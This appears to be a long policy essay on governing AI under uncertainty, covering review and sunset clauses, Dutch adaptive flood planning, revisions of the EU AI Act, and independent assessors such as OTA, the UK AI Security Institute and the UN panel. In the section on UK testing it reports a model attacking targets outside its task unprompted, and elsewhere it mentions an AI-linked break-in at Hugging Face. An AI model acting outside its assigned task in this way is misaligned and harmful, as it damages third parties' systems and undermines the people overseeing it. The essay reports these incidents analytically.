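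Nobody has tried the registry, and companies have reasons to resist it. Mengesha acknowledges that a vague policy preserves bargaining power with regulators and rivals, while a precise one limits what managers can do later. False alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed dangers let harm build up.

The bond would also have to be large. If a pause costs a company $50 million and the authority has a 40% chance of proving that the trigger was met, only a bond above $125 million makes the pause cheaper than ignoring the plan. For a capability score like METR's, with its three answers, the chance of proof could be much lower, and the bond might need to be much larger. The registry would be easier to enforce with triggers that several parties can observe, such as a confirmed theft of a model or an intrusion into another company's systems. These events happen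 only after prevention has failed, so they can't replace capability tests, but a government could require plans for them now.

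## Laws that schedule their own revision

A threshold in a statute stays the same until somebody changes it, even if the technology advances. Legislators can plan for this by scheduling a revision or making one easier. These provisions differ most in what happens if nobody acts.

| Device | How it works | New information expected | Who must act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review clause | An official body has to evaluate the law by a set date | How well the law has worked | The evaluator, then the legislature | The law continues unchanged |
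| Sunset clause | The law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it | Whether the law is still worth having | The legislature | The law lapses |
| Power to amend | A minister or agency may change a technical limit without a new statute | Changes in the technology or in how to measure it | The minister or agency, sometimes subject to a veto | The old limit stays |
| Time-limited experiment | The government suspends a rule, or tries a new one, in some places for a fixed period | Results with and without the rule | The government, which adopts or drops the change | The old rule returns |
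| Regulatory sandbox | Firms test a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed | What the product does and where the rules fit it badly | The regulator, which revises its guidance or asks for a new law | The firm leaves and the rules stay the same |

A review clause and a sunset clause call for similar evidence but have opposite defaults. Suppose a legislature requires AI companies to report incidents for five years, and there is a 60% chance that the duty will still be useful at the end. Keeping a useless duty would cost 1, and losing a useful one would cost 3. (These figures are invented.) If the legislature has a 40% chance of making the right decision on time and otherwise does nothing, the expected loss is

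- with a review clause: 0.6 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.24
- with a sunset clause: 0.6 × 0.6 × 3 = 1.08

But an expiry date puts pressure on legislators to decide in time. If it raised the chance of a timely decision to 90%, the expected loss under the sunset clause would fall to 0.1 × 0.6 × 3 = 0.18, slightly less than under the review clause.

An expiry date doesn't always push legislators to act in time. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection when they share data about cyberattacks, had support in both parties. But it lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress couldn't agree on the spending bill that would have extended it, and Congress didn't revive it until November.

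Temporary experiments can delay permanent rules. In July 2020 the British government began trials of rented electric scooters, which it expected to last a year. It has since extended them repeatedly instead of settling the permanent rules. Regulatory sandboxes also provide limited evidence, because firms volunteer for them and those with the riskiest products may stay away.

### Planned adaptation in American regulation

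Four successive American presidents, from Jimmy Carter to Bill Clinton, told federal agencies to review their old regulations. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for programmes that had done so. They began with a summary of the 1992 review under George H. W. Bush, the only one of these efforts whose results were publicly documented. The summary covered nearly 40 agencies and yielded 11 candidates. Lawyers, officials and others suggested 12 more, and nine government-wide initiatives brought the total to 32.

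More than half of the 32 failed the basic test of having been carried out and changed the substance of a rule. The failures included six promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any of these had been kept. Some of the remaining agencies changed rules without gathering new evidence, while others gathered evidence but left their rules as they were. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on how its rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used the studies to adjust a rule.

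Five of the 32 programmes qualified, covering air-quality standards, aviation safety, the safety of medicines already on sale, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. McCray and his co-authors call this approach *planned adaptation*, in which the government commits in advance to re-examining a policy and arranges to produce new evidence for that re-examination. The result suggests that a promise to review a rule achieves little by itself, but the search was informal, so five out of 32 isn't a success rate for regulation in general.

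Air quality regulation is the most developed of the five. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits for major pollutants every five years. EPA scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, and outside specialists check the summary before policy officials consider a new limit. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme on fine particles, timed to inform the coming reviews. As the evidence improved, the EPA moved from regulating all suspended particles to regulating those under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5, because smaller particles do more harm.

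Estimates that McCray and colleagues cite attribute about three-quarters of the benefits of all federal regulation to clean-air rules, and 90% of those benefits, or about two-thirds of the total, to controlling particles. Yet EPA has often missed the five-year deadline for reviews, and it started several only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to.

In all five programmes, one group assesses the evidence and another decides whether to change the rule. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Congress made the board fully independent after cargo doors failed on some DC-10s in 1974 and critics accused the regulator of resisting the board's advice. The researchers found that planned adaptation, where it existed, had generally come from outside the agency. Agencies had reasons to resist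 it. A rule that may soon change is harder to enforce, reversals make an agency look weak, and re-examining old rules uses money that officials need for new ones.

A loss of funding can also end a review cycle without anyone repealing it. Scientists reviewed the human nutrition standards about every five years until core funding from the National Institutes of Health stopped in 1995. Since then, each review has depended on finding sponsors.

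### Preparing the next measure in the Netherlands

Dutch flood and water officials go further by preparing several possible next steps as well as the next review. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out the method. A *signpost* is something that officials monitor, such as sea level, and a *trigger* is the value at which they start a prepared measure. A measure reaches its *tipping point* when it can no longer meet the government's target. The date when this happens is its *sell-by date*, which depends on how fast conditions change. Planners draw the measures as lines on a diagram like a metro map, with stations where the government can change lines.

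Haasnoot and her colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water for much of the country. They defined success as no floods, and a water shortage no more than about once in ten years, over the next century. Some of the measures they compared were:

| Measure | Sell-by date | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the lake's level more flexibly | 2030–2040 | Little or none |
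| Raise the level by 0.1 m, using existing dikes and sluices | 2050–2060 | Little or none |
| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 | Low |
| Raise the level by 0.6 m | 2070–2090 | Low |
| Switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 | Moderate |
| Raise the level by 1.1 m | After 2100 | Moderate |

The government could begin with more efficient water use, which people with quite different views of the state's role could accept. If that stopped being enough, it could raise the lake slightly, and later either raise it further or help farmers change crops. Those last two measures would work for longest, but starting with them makes little sense because the country may never need them. Meanwhile, the government would have to keep both options open, for example by restricting building where a higher lake would cause flooding and by paying for research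 on crops. It could delay large works until old sluices needed replacing anyway.

The dates came from expert judgement and earlier studies, and the researchers call the exercise a first, tentative test. The dates depend heavily on the target. The original estimate was that the existing policy would last 30 years if the country accepted a shortage once in a hundred years, while later modelling suggested about 50 years if it accepted one every ten years. If politicians leave the target vague, no one can say when a measure has failed.

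Officials also have to act before the tipping point, since pumps and barriers take years to build. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) defines the latest moment to decide as the tipping point minus the *lead time*, which is the time needed to study, prepare and build the next measure. A good signpost gives a reliable warning before that moment. Sea level is a better signpost than flood damage, which has many causes, although damage may do more to convince officials to act.

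### How the Dutch system has worked

The Dutch government does much of this. *The approach*, from the Delta Programme, describes an annual report to parliament, a full review every six years and a Signal Group of experts who look for developments that might change the plans. After the group warned that sea-level rise might be accelerating, the infrastructure minister launched a research programme in 2019.

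The programme finished in June 2026. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Afronding Kennisprogramma zeespiegelstijging* (2026), the minister's letter to parliament about the results, ties measures to metres of sea-level rise. River water will eventually stop flowing into the sea by gravity, so the country will depend on pumps. This will happen at IJmuiden from a rise of 0.4 metres and at the Afsluitdijk, the dam that closes off the IJsselmeer, from 0.8 to 1.0 metres. The present system of dikes and storm barriers can technically cope with a rise of at least 3 metres. Researchers chose this approach because climate scenarios change regularly. A new scenario changes when a rise of 0.4 metres is expected, but the pumps are still needed at that level.

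The second six-yearly review began in mid-2023, according to HHNK's *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, and reached the minister on 7 September 2026. DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) reports that the commissioner, Co Verdaas, wants annual spending on water and climate protection to rise from about 1% of GDP to at least 2%. He also wants to start preparing now to replace the Maeslantkering, the storm barrier near Rotterdam. The ministry expects to replace it between 2070 and 2100, mainly because of its age, so the lead time could be more than forty years.

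The review shows that the system can detect when the current course isn't enough, but ministers still have to find the money. The method also needs close cooperation between those who monitor and those who decide, and *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea level rise* finds limited collaboration between Dutch scientists and policymakers. Van Buuren, Lawrence and colleagues argue that success depends on a country's administrative tradition, so other countries may find the method harder to copy.

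### From decades to months

Sea level is unusually well suited to this kind of planning because it rises slowly and a metre will be the same length in 2070 as it is now. By contrast, the length of the longest software tasks that AI could complete about half the time grew more than a hundredfold during the three years of the second Dutch review.

Lead time is the main difficulty. Suppose a safeguard must be in place by the time AI can complete 40-hour tasks, and a new law takes two years to write, pass and enforce. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, legislators have to start when it can complete 3.7-hour tasks. If it doubles every three months, they have to start when it can complete tasks of about 9 minutes. Estimates for different periods support both rates, so a legislature could start too late while believing it still had time.

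If officials already had the legal power and a tested safeguard, and needed only three months to introduce it, they would have to start at 30 hours on the slower trend and 20 hours on the faster one. A shorter lead time reduces how much they need to know about the future, which is a more specific reason to prepare than the general value of keeping options open. Officials would still need a usable measurement. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11 hours to more than 270, which would leave them unsure whether the model had passed either trigger.

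Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests that public institutions review their AI arrangements every three or six months and set triggers that automatically tighten controls, though he hasn't tested the proposal. A hospital could follow that timetable for its own use of AI, but a quarterly review would help a parliament little if each change still took two years.

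The Dutch method may work better for the slower effects of AI than for a dangerous capability that arrives with a single new model and leaves no time to watch a trend before choosing a response. Employment, school results and demand for electricity tend to change over years, and governments already measure them. A labour ministry could prepare a retraining scheme and a wage-insurance scheme, then choose between them when displaced workers began taking longer to find jobs.

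### How the EU AI Act revises itself

The AI Act uses several of the devices in the table. As adopted in 2024, it requires the European Commission to

- consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants
- report by 2 August 2028, and every four years afterwards, on whether the law should cover new high-risk areas and whether its transparency and supervision rules need changing
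- evaluate the whole Act by 2 August 2029, and every four years afterwards.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can itself add uses within the existing high-risk areas. For most other changes, it has to propose an amendment, which the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers must pass. If the Commission's report is late or recommends no changes, the law stays as it is.

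The Commission can change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations used to train a model, or add other indicators, through a faster procedure, the *delegated act*. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. By comparison, the Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The Commission is supposed to use the power when better algorithms or hardware make the threshold outdated, but the Act sets no deadline for deciding whether they have.

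Legislators could end that dependence on the Commission by making the threshold adjust automatically each year. But the formula would build in a forecast of technical progress, and somebody would have to correct it if the forecast proved wrong. Requiring a published decision by a fixed date, even a decision to change nothing, would at least prevent the threshold from staying in place only because nobody had reviewed it.

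The Commission's power lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, which avoids an accidental lapse. The Commission must report on the power at least nine months before the five years end, but the power continues even if neither institution responds.

The Act also requires national authorities to set up regulatory sandboxes. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines but remains liable for harm to others. The authorities report what they learn to the Commission's AI Office. This becomes planned adaptation only if the Commission uses the reports to change rules; otherwise the sandboxes will repeat the experience of the American highway studies.

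### Why Europe delayed its high-risk duties

The Act's first major revision came through an ordinary amending law, outside the scheduled reviews. The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to a *National Law Review* report that month, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. It postponed the duties for uses such as hiring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law by a year, to 2 August 2028.

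Evidence about the technology explains little of this. The Commission didn't base its case on a finding that AI in hiring or education was safer than legislators had thought. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, came closest to arguing from evidence in September 2025, when he called for a pause until Europe better understood the drawbacks of the high-risk rules. But rules produce little evidence about their drawbacks before they take effect, so such a pause needs its own research programme. The same law did respond to a visible harm with a ban, starting in December 2026, on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

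Missing standards are a stronger explanation. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following detailed technical standards. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver these by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Without standards, a company would have had to guess what counted as adequate testing or human oversight. Some countries were also late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the rules.

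The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, fits this account. The duties would have begun a set period after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or on the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. This trigger was much like the Dutch ones, except that companies help write the standards and some would have gained from finishing them late. Parliament and the Council kept only the dates. Fixed dates are easier to plan around, but the duties will not start sooner if the standards are ready early, and the original problem will return if the standards are late again.

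There was also plenty of political pressure, though it is harder to measure. In July 2025 the leaders of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, and the American government was attacking European technology rules. The Commission publicly ruled out a pause that month and proposed one four months later. The standards were already late in July, so their absence alone doesn't explain the reversal, although by autumn it may have become clearer how late they would be.

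The Commission could also have written *common specifications* itself, which the Act allows when the standards bodies fail to deliver, but it may have lacked the time and expertise. Still, the most plausible reading is that the missing standards created a real problem and political pressure helped determine the remedy. In the terms used by McCray and his co-authors, Europe changed its rules without learning much about the risks they address.

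The delay also makes it harder for officials to learn how the duties work in practice. On the original timetable, officials would have had 36 months of experience with most high-risk duties before the full evaluation due in August 2029. They will now have 20, unless legislators postpone the evaluation too. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so a later start leaves more systems outside the rules.

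### What frequent revision costs

A company that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than it had to, and one that bet on a delay came out ahead. Suppose, again with invented figures, that preparing early wastes 2 if the deadline moves and failing to prepare costs 6 if it doesn't. A company should then wait if it thinks the chance of a delay is above 75%. Each postponement raises companies' estimates of that chance for the next deadline. If enough of them wait, legislators will again face an industry that isn't ready, and the case for another delay will look stronger.

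Stability has some value even when a rule is imperfect. McCray and colleagues speculate that regulated firms may prefer a poor rule to a changing one that upsets their plans. They also suggest that public-interest groups may fear being at a disadvantage if they have to argue the same case repeatedly. A large AI company can send lawyers to every consultation, while a small charity may manage one every few years. Annual reviews could therefore weaken a rule even when the evidence for it has not changed.

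Legislators can limit the costs of scheduled revision by deciding in advance which parts of a law they expect to change. A duty to test powerful models could be permanent, while the threshold that defines "powerful" could come up for decision every year. Legislators could also require that any proposal to change the threshold sooner cite new evidence. This would discourage companies from reopening the question just because they lost the last time, but only if someone with no stake in the outcome judged whether the evidence was new.

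## Independent bodies that assess and publish uncertainty

Such a judge is hard to find because the people who know most about a new technology usually work for the companies that sell it or for officials who have already backed it. Governments have set up expert bodies to get round this problem. Five features should make such a body more likely to report uncertainty faithfully and officials more likely to listen: independence from anyone with a stake in the answer, access to information that companies and agencies keep private, published probabilities, regular scoring of past forecasts, and a duty on the government to reply.

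| Body | Independence | Private information | Probabilities | Scoring | Duty to reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment, US Congress, closed 1995 | From the president, but Congress set its budget each year | Federal agencies had to supply it | Not required | Not required | No |
| Strategic Futures Group, US intelligence, closed 2025 | None from the director of national intelligence | Classified material | Not required | Not required | No |
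| UK AI Security Institute | From AI companies, but not from ministers | If the developer agrees | Mostly test results | Not required | No |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Members promise to take no instructions | What developers choose to share | Not required | Not required | No |
| Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), UK | Set out in law | A legal right to government data | Fan charts | Every year | Yes |

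Only the OBR has all five features, and it still spent years forecasting a recovery in British productivity that didn't come. The features make such an error easier to see and harder to ignore, but they don't prevent it.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because members felt, as one of them put it in the debate, "outmanned and outgunned" by the executive branch's experts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) describes how it worked. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its board. The chair of any committee could request a study, including on behalf of the minority party. Federal departments had to give OTA the information it requested, and the board could issue subpoenas. OTA's staff and contractors set out the options and their likely effects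 without recommending one. Over two decades they produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

Many members of Congress admired the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), but a full assessment typically took 18 months to two years, and some reports arrived after Congress had voted. Critics also complained of bias, most seriously over a 1984 paper that doubted President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of setting out to discredit the plan, in an article in which it also praised OTA's quality controls. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the paper, and they commended it, though Heritage regarded all three as unsympathetic to missile defence.

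Republicans won the House in 1994 after forty years in the minority and wanted to cut spending. Ron Packard, who led the case for closing OTA, told the House that it had "done a good job" but that other agencies did the same thing. The House had not appointed its members that year to the board meant to defend OTA, so half the board's seats were empty. OTA closed on 30 September 1995, as *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) had reported it would.

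Closing OTA saved $22 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995). The government had spent $2.8 billion on the cancelled enrichment plant at Portsmouth, enough to fund OTA at that rate for 127 years, ignoring inflation. An office that prevented one such mistake in a century would have saved more than it cost. But a good assessment doesn't save money by itself. GAO, Congress's audit office, had questioned the case for the Portsmouth plant three years before it was cancelled.

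Later events have not supported Packard's claim about duplication. Congress briefly requested more studies from the National Academies, a private scientific organisation. GAO began assessing technology in 2002 and had produced 16 assessments by 2019, fewer than one a year. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science savvy Congress refuses to die* notes disagreement about whether they matched the quality of OTA's. GAO set up a larger team in 2019, which grew to more than 100 experts in two years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Returning science and technology assessment to Congress* welcomes this growth but raises concerns about GAO's risk-averse culture. The team also has no board of legislators to connect its work to upcoming decisions in Congress.

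### The end of *Global Trends*

The Strategic Futures Group had much weaker protection than OTA because one official could close it. It was the long-range forecasting unit of the National Intelligence Council, which answers to the director of national intelligence. Every four or five years since 1997, the council had published *Global Trends*, a report on the next 15 to 20 years. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director at the time, abolished the group and canceled the edition its staff had already drafted.

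ODNI's *Fact Sheet* accuses the group of using its work to push a partisan agenda and claims that the draft broke professional standards of analysis, but it quotes nothing from the draft as support. It also objects that the agenda "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities", which isn't evidence that the analysis was wrong. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reports another explanation from former officials, that the report's treatment of climate change was awkward for an administration that supports fossil fuels. Cost may have mattered too, since Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that the whole office would shrink from nearly 2,000 people to about 1,300. Without the draft, outsiders can't tell whether the group's analysis was bad, unwelcome or both.

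The group's defenders also had trouble demonstrating its skill. In *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, the columnist Paul Pillar credits earlier editions with identifying global pandemics and rising migration as possibilities. That is weak evidence of skill, because a report that lists dozens of possibilities will usually include some that happen. If the authors had given probabilities for a few developments that readers could check within four years, each new edition could have opened with a score for the previous edition's forecasts. A good record might not have saved the group, but the scores would have made the accusation of bias easier to test.

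### What the UK AI Security Institute can test

AI assessors need access to models that companies own. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, tests frontier models for dangers such as helping people carry out cyberattacks. It has no legal power to demand a model, so it relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. They sometimes do so before release and with safeguards switched off, which lets the institute measure abilities that the public never sees.

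In September 2026 the institute published results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra attacked targets outside its task without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the victim relies on. The test was a simulation, and OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks were off.

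Those conditions matter as much as the percentage. Suppose, using invented figures, that people give Astra 1,000 comparable tasks a year and the filters stop 95% of the attacks. About 15 attacks a year would then get through (1,000 × 0.292 × 0.05). If the filters stopped 99.9%, about one would get through every three years. The institute measured the 29.2%, but a minister who wants to know the danger also needs the number of tasks and the share of attacks the filters stop, which the developer is best placed to supply.

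In a 2024 account of its approach, the institute explained that its tests are not comprehensive and that it doesn't aim to declare any system safe. It publishes selected results and withholds details that could help attackers, reveal trade secrets or let developers prepare for the test. These reasons are sound, but when the institute publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether the model did well or nobody tested it.

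The institute is also less independent of ministers than of AI companies, and ministers want those companies to invest in Britain. A government can weaken an assessor it dislikes without closing it, for example by narrowing its remit. In February 2025 the government removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit and changed its name from the AI Safety Institute.

### Evaluators and auditors inside AI companies

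In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator inside a company could watch training and internal tests as they happen. The July break-in at Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI test, so an evaluator who received only finished models would have missed it. METR investigated the incident afterwards.

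Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

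The arrangements that have already produced results are more modest than these promises. They are tests such as the British institute's, which depend on the developer's consent, and occasional investigations like METR's. To judge whether the promised arrangements go further, an outsider would need to know who chooses the evaluators, who pays them, who can dismiss them, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. If the company controls all of this, the evaluators are not independent, even though they have access.

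*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on how much this matters in another industry, run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the regulator instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. AI companies could pay into a similar fund. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because methods for measuring a model's behaviour are less settled than those for measuring the dust in a chimney.

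### The UN panel's first reports

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI depends even more on what companies disclose. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The panel's mandate is to assess evidence without prescribing policy, and it excludes military uses of AI.

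The panel published its first assessment, the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in July, about three months after its first meeting. The panel warns that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It also lists questions it can't yet answer with confidence, including how AI will affect employment and whether time saved on individual tasks will add up to faster growth. On jobs, it reports that US employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. Reporting both findings is more useful to a labour minister than saying that economists disagree, because the contrast suggests that a country's institutions may affect the outcome.

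The panel attaches no probabilities to these gaps. Its report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. This makes it easier for forty people to sign, but readers cannot tell who dissented or about what.

The panel's second publication, a brief released in September, concerned the Hugging Face break-in. The UN's announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but doesn't treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable either. But the announcement also warns that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", and dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* led with that word. At an event the same day, Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, asked people to separate what scientists know from what they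 can only "plausibly extrapolate", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*.

The panel could make that distinction harder to overlook by asking each of its forty members to estimate the probability that AI agents will break into another company's systems within a year, and publishing every answer. Readers would see how much the members disagree, and a year later they could start to score the estimates against what happened.

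The panel's independence is also in dispute. One member is an executive at Google DeepMind. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleges close ties between the panel and donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that the UN has acknowledged conflicts of interest. Excluding everyone with such ties would deprive the panel of a good deal of expertise, so publishing the ties in full is probably the better remedy.

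### Forecasting tournaments in government

Intelligence agencies have gone furthest in scoring forecasts. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of American intelligence, ran a tournament in which university teams forecast world events, such as whether a leader would lose office by a given date. IARPA wanted the teams to beat the average forecast of a control group by 20% in the first year and 50% by the fourth. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, beat the control group's average by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. A 60% improvement would cut a Brier score, a measure of forecast error, from 0.20 to 0.08. IARPA then dropped the other teams.

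The project gave volunteers brief training in probability, put some of them in teams, and moved the most accurate 2% into groups of "superforecasters". It also gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the combined forecast away from 50%. When forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, their average tends to be too cautious, because nobody has seen everything. One way to correct an average *p* is

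*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

With *a* = 2, an average forecast of 70% becomes 84%. But if the forecasters had all got their information from the same newspaper, the correction would make the combined forecast overconfident.

The project also reportedly did about 30% better than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. But the analysts' forecasts came from a lightly used internal prediction market, and part of the gap probably reflects the project's better method of combining answers. Most of the questions had answers within a year, so the results don't show that anyone can forecast the effects of AI in 2040.

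Britain's Cabinet Office launched a forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. *The Economist* reported a year later that 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it. The government has published little about their accuracy, so outsiders can't tell whether ministers should rely on them.

Scoring doesn't guarantee that a forecaster will learn quickly. The OBR has to assess the accuracy of its forecasts every year, yet it was slow to give up its optimism about productivity. It could always argue that the recovery was merely late, since past errors don't prove that the next year will be the same.

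### Why accurate forecasts go unused

The US intelligence community closed its prediction market in 2020, after ten years. Friedman, who surveyed the NATO officials, studied the market's history with Laura Resnick Samotin and Michael Horowitz, and they attributed its failure to catch on largely to bureaucratic obstacles. Analysts build careers on written reports, and a website that scores everyone's forecasts can embarrass senior people. In 2025 ODNI told IARPA to invest in near-term problems instead of long-term concepts, which makes another long tournament less likely.

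Forecasts also go unused because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a bare probability doesn't show what a particular action would change. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a serious AI accident at 20%, and think a proposed safety law has an even chance of passing. Each of these beliefs fits that forecast:

| Belief about the law | Chance of an accident if it passes | Chance if it fails | Overall |
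|---|---|---|---|
| It works | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| It does nothing | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| It backfires | 30% | 10% | 20% |

If an accident would cost 100, the law is worth up to 20 in the first row and nothing in the second, and it does harm in the third. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend asking conditional questions about the chance of an accident with the law and the chance without it.

Conditional forecasts also need careful reading. Legislators are more likely to pass a safety law when AI looks dangerous, so forecasters might expect more accidents with the law than without it, even if it works. The question should ask what would happen if the law passed or failed for reasons unrelated to the danger. Conditional forecasts are useful to ministers but harder to verify, because the law either passes or fails and nobody can check the forecast for the other outcome.

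### The duty to reply

Ministers can ignore a well-designed forecast unless they are required to respond to it. The British Charter for Budget Responsibility requires the Treasury to respond to the reports on fiscal risks by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), and the Treasury responded to the July 2025 report that November. The OBR gave the Treasury the final text of its 2026 report on 3 July and said that no minister, adviser or official had pressed it to change anything.

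The duty ensures that someone in the Treasury reads the report and has to defend a position in public. It doesn't require the Treasury to change a policy, and ministers can reply in general terms because the OBR describes risks without recommending measures. Under a stricter US rule for transport safety, the transport secretary has 90 days to say whether the department will carry out a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, and must give reasons for refusing. An AI assessor could adapt this rule by asking ministers which probability they have assumed for each major risk and what evidence would change their plan, though no government has tested this.

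No one is obliged to reply to the UN panel. António Guterres, the secretary-general, endorsed its September brief within hours, and on the same day 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. But those countries had presumably negotiated the declaration before the brief appeared, and most UN members said nothing.

### Blind spots, borrowed authority and closure

Even a body with all five features can be wrong if its experts share the same mistaken belief. If *n* experts are equally accurate on average and the correlation between their errors is *r*, their average is as accurate as that of

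*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, the forty members of the UN panel would be worth about two. At 0.1 they would be worth about eight. The panel's members come from every region, but they read much of the same research and depend on the same few companies for data. Nor does a second panel necessarily help. Bengio leads the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, so a government that finds them in agreement has less confirmation than it might think.

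Competition between forecasting teams is the best-tested remedy. IARPA found out which team had the right method by scoring several on the same questions. This approach works for events that happen soon. For distant events, a government can pay a second group to challenge the first group's assumptions, as Sarma and colleagues suggest for influential AI forecasts, but nobody has shown that this makes long-range forecasts more accurate.

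An official body can also lend its authority to one side of a dispute. OTA tried to avoid this by listing options and letting both parties oversee its work. This satisfied many members of Congress for two decades but failed to protect OTA over missile defence, where a technical finding had obvious political implications. Another approach is to publish individual views. The Bank of England's interest-rate committee has published each member's vote since the 1990s, and investors have coped with seeing its experts disagree. Members of a panel that works by consensus might object that named estimates would expose them to pressure from their own governments, in which case the panel could publish the estimates without names.

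The hardest objection to answer is that governments can close these bodies. A statute alone doesn't prevent this. The law that created OTA is still in force, but Congress stopped funding it. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive it, but the final budget left the money out. Multi-year funding would make a sudden closure harder, and a rule that drafts become public on a fixed date would have prevented the loss of the last *Global Trends*. The OBR has a statute and a public role in every budget, and the Treasury must respond to it. It has survived since 2010 under governments of both main parties. The UN panel doesn't depend on any single government's vote, though it relies on voluntary donors, including Germany, Japan and Spain.

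Sarma and colleagues recommend spreading the work across universities, charities, governments and international bodies, so that no single decision can end it. This would also reduce shared blind spots, provided the groups didn't all use the same data. But opponents of any one body could then argue, as Packard did in 1995 when he defended closing OTA, that other agencies already do its job.
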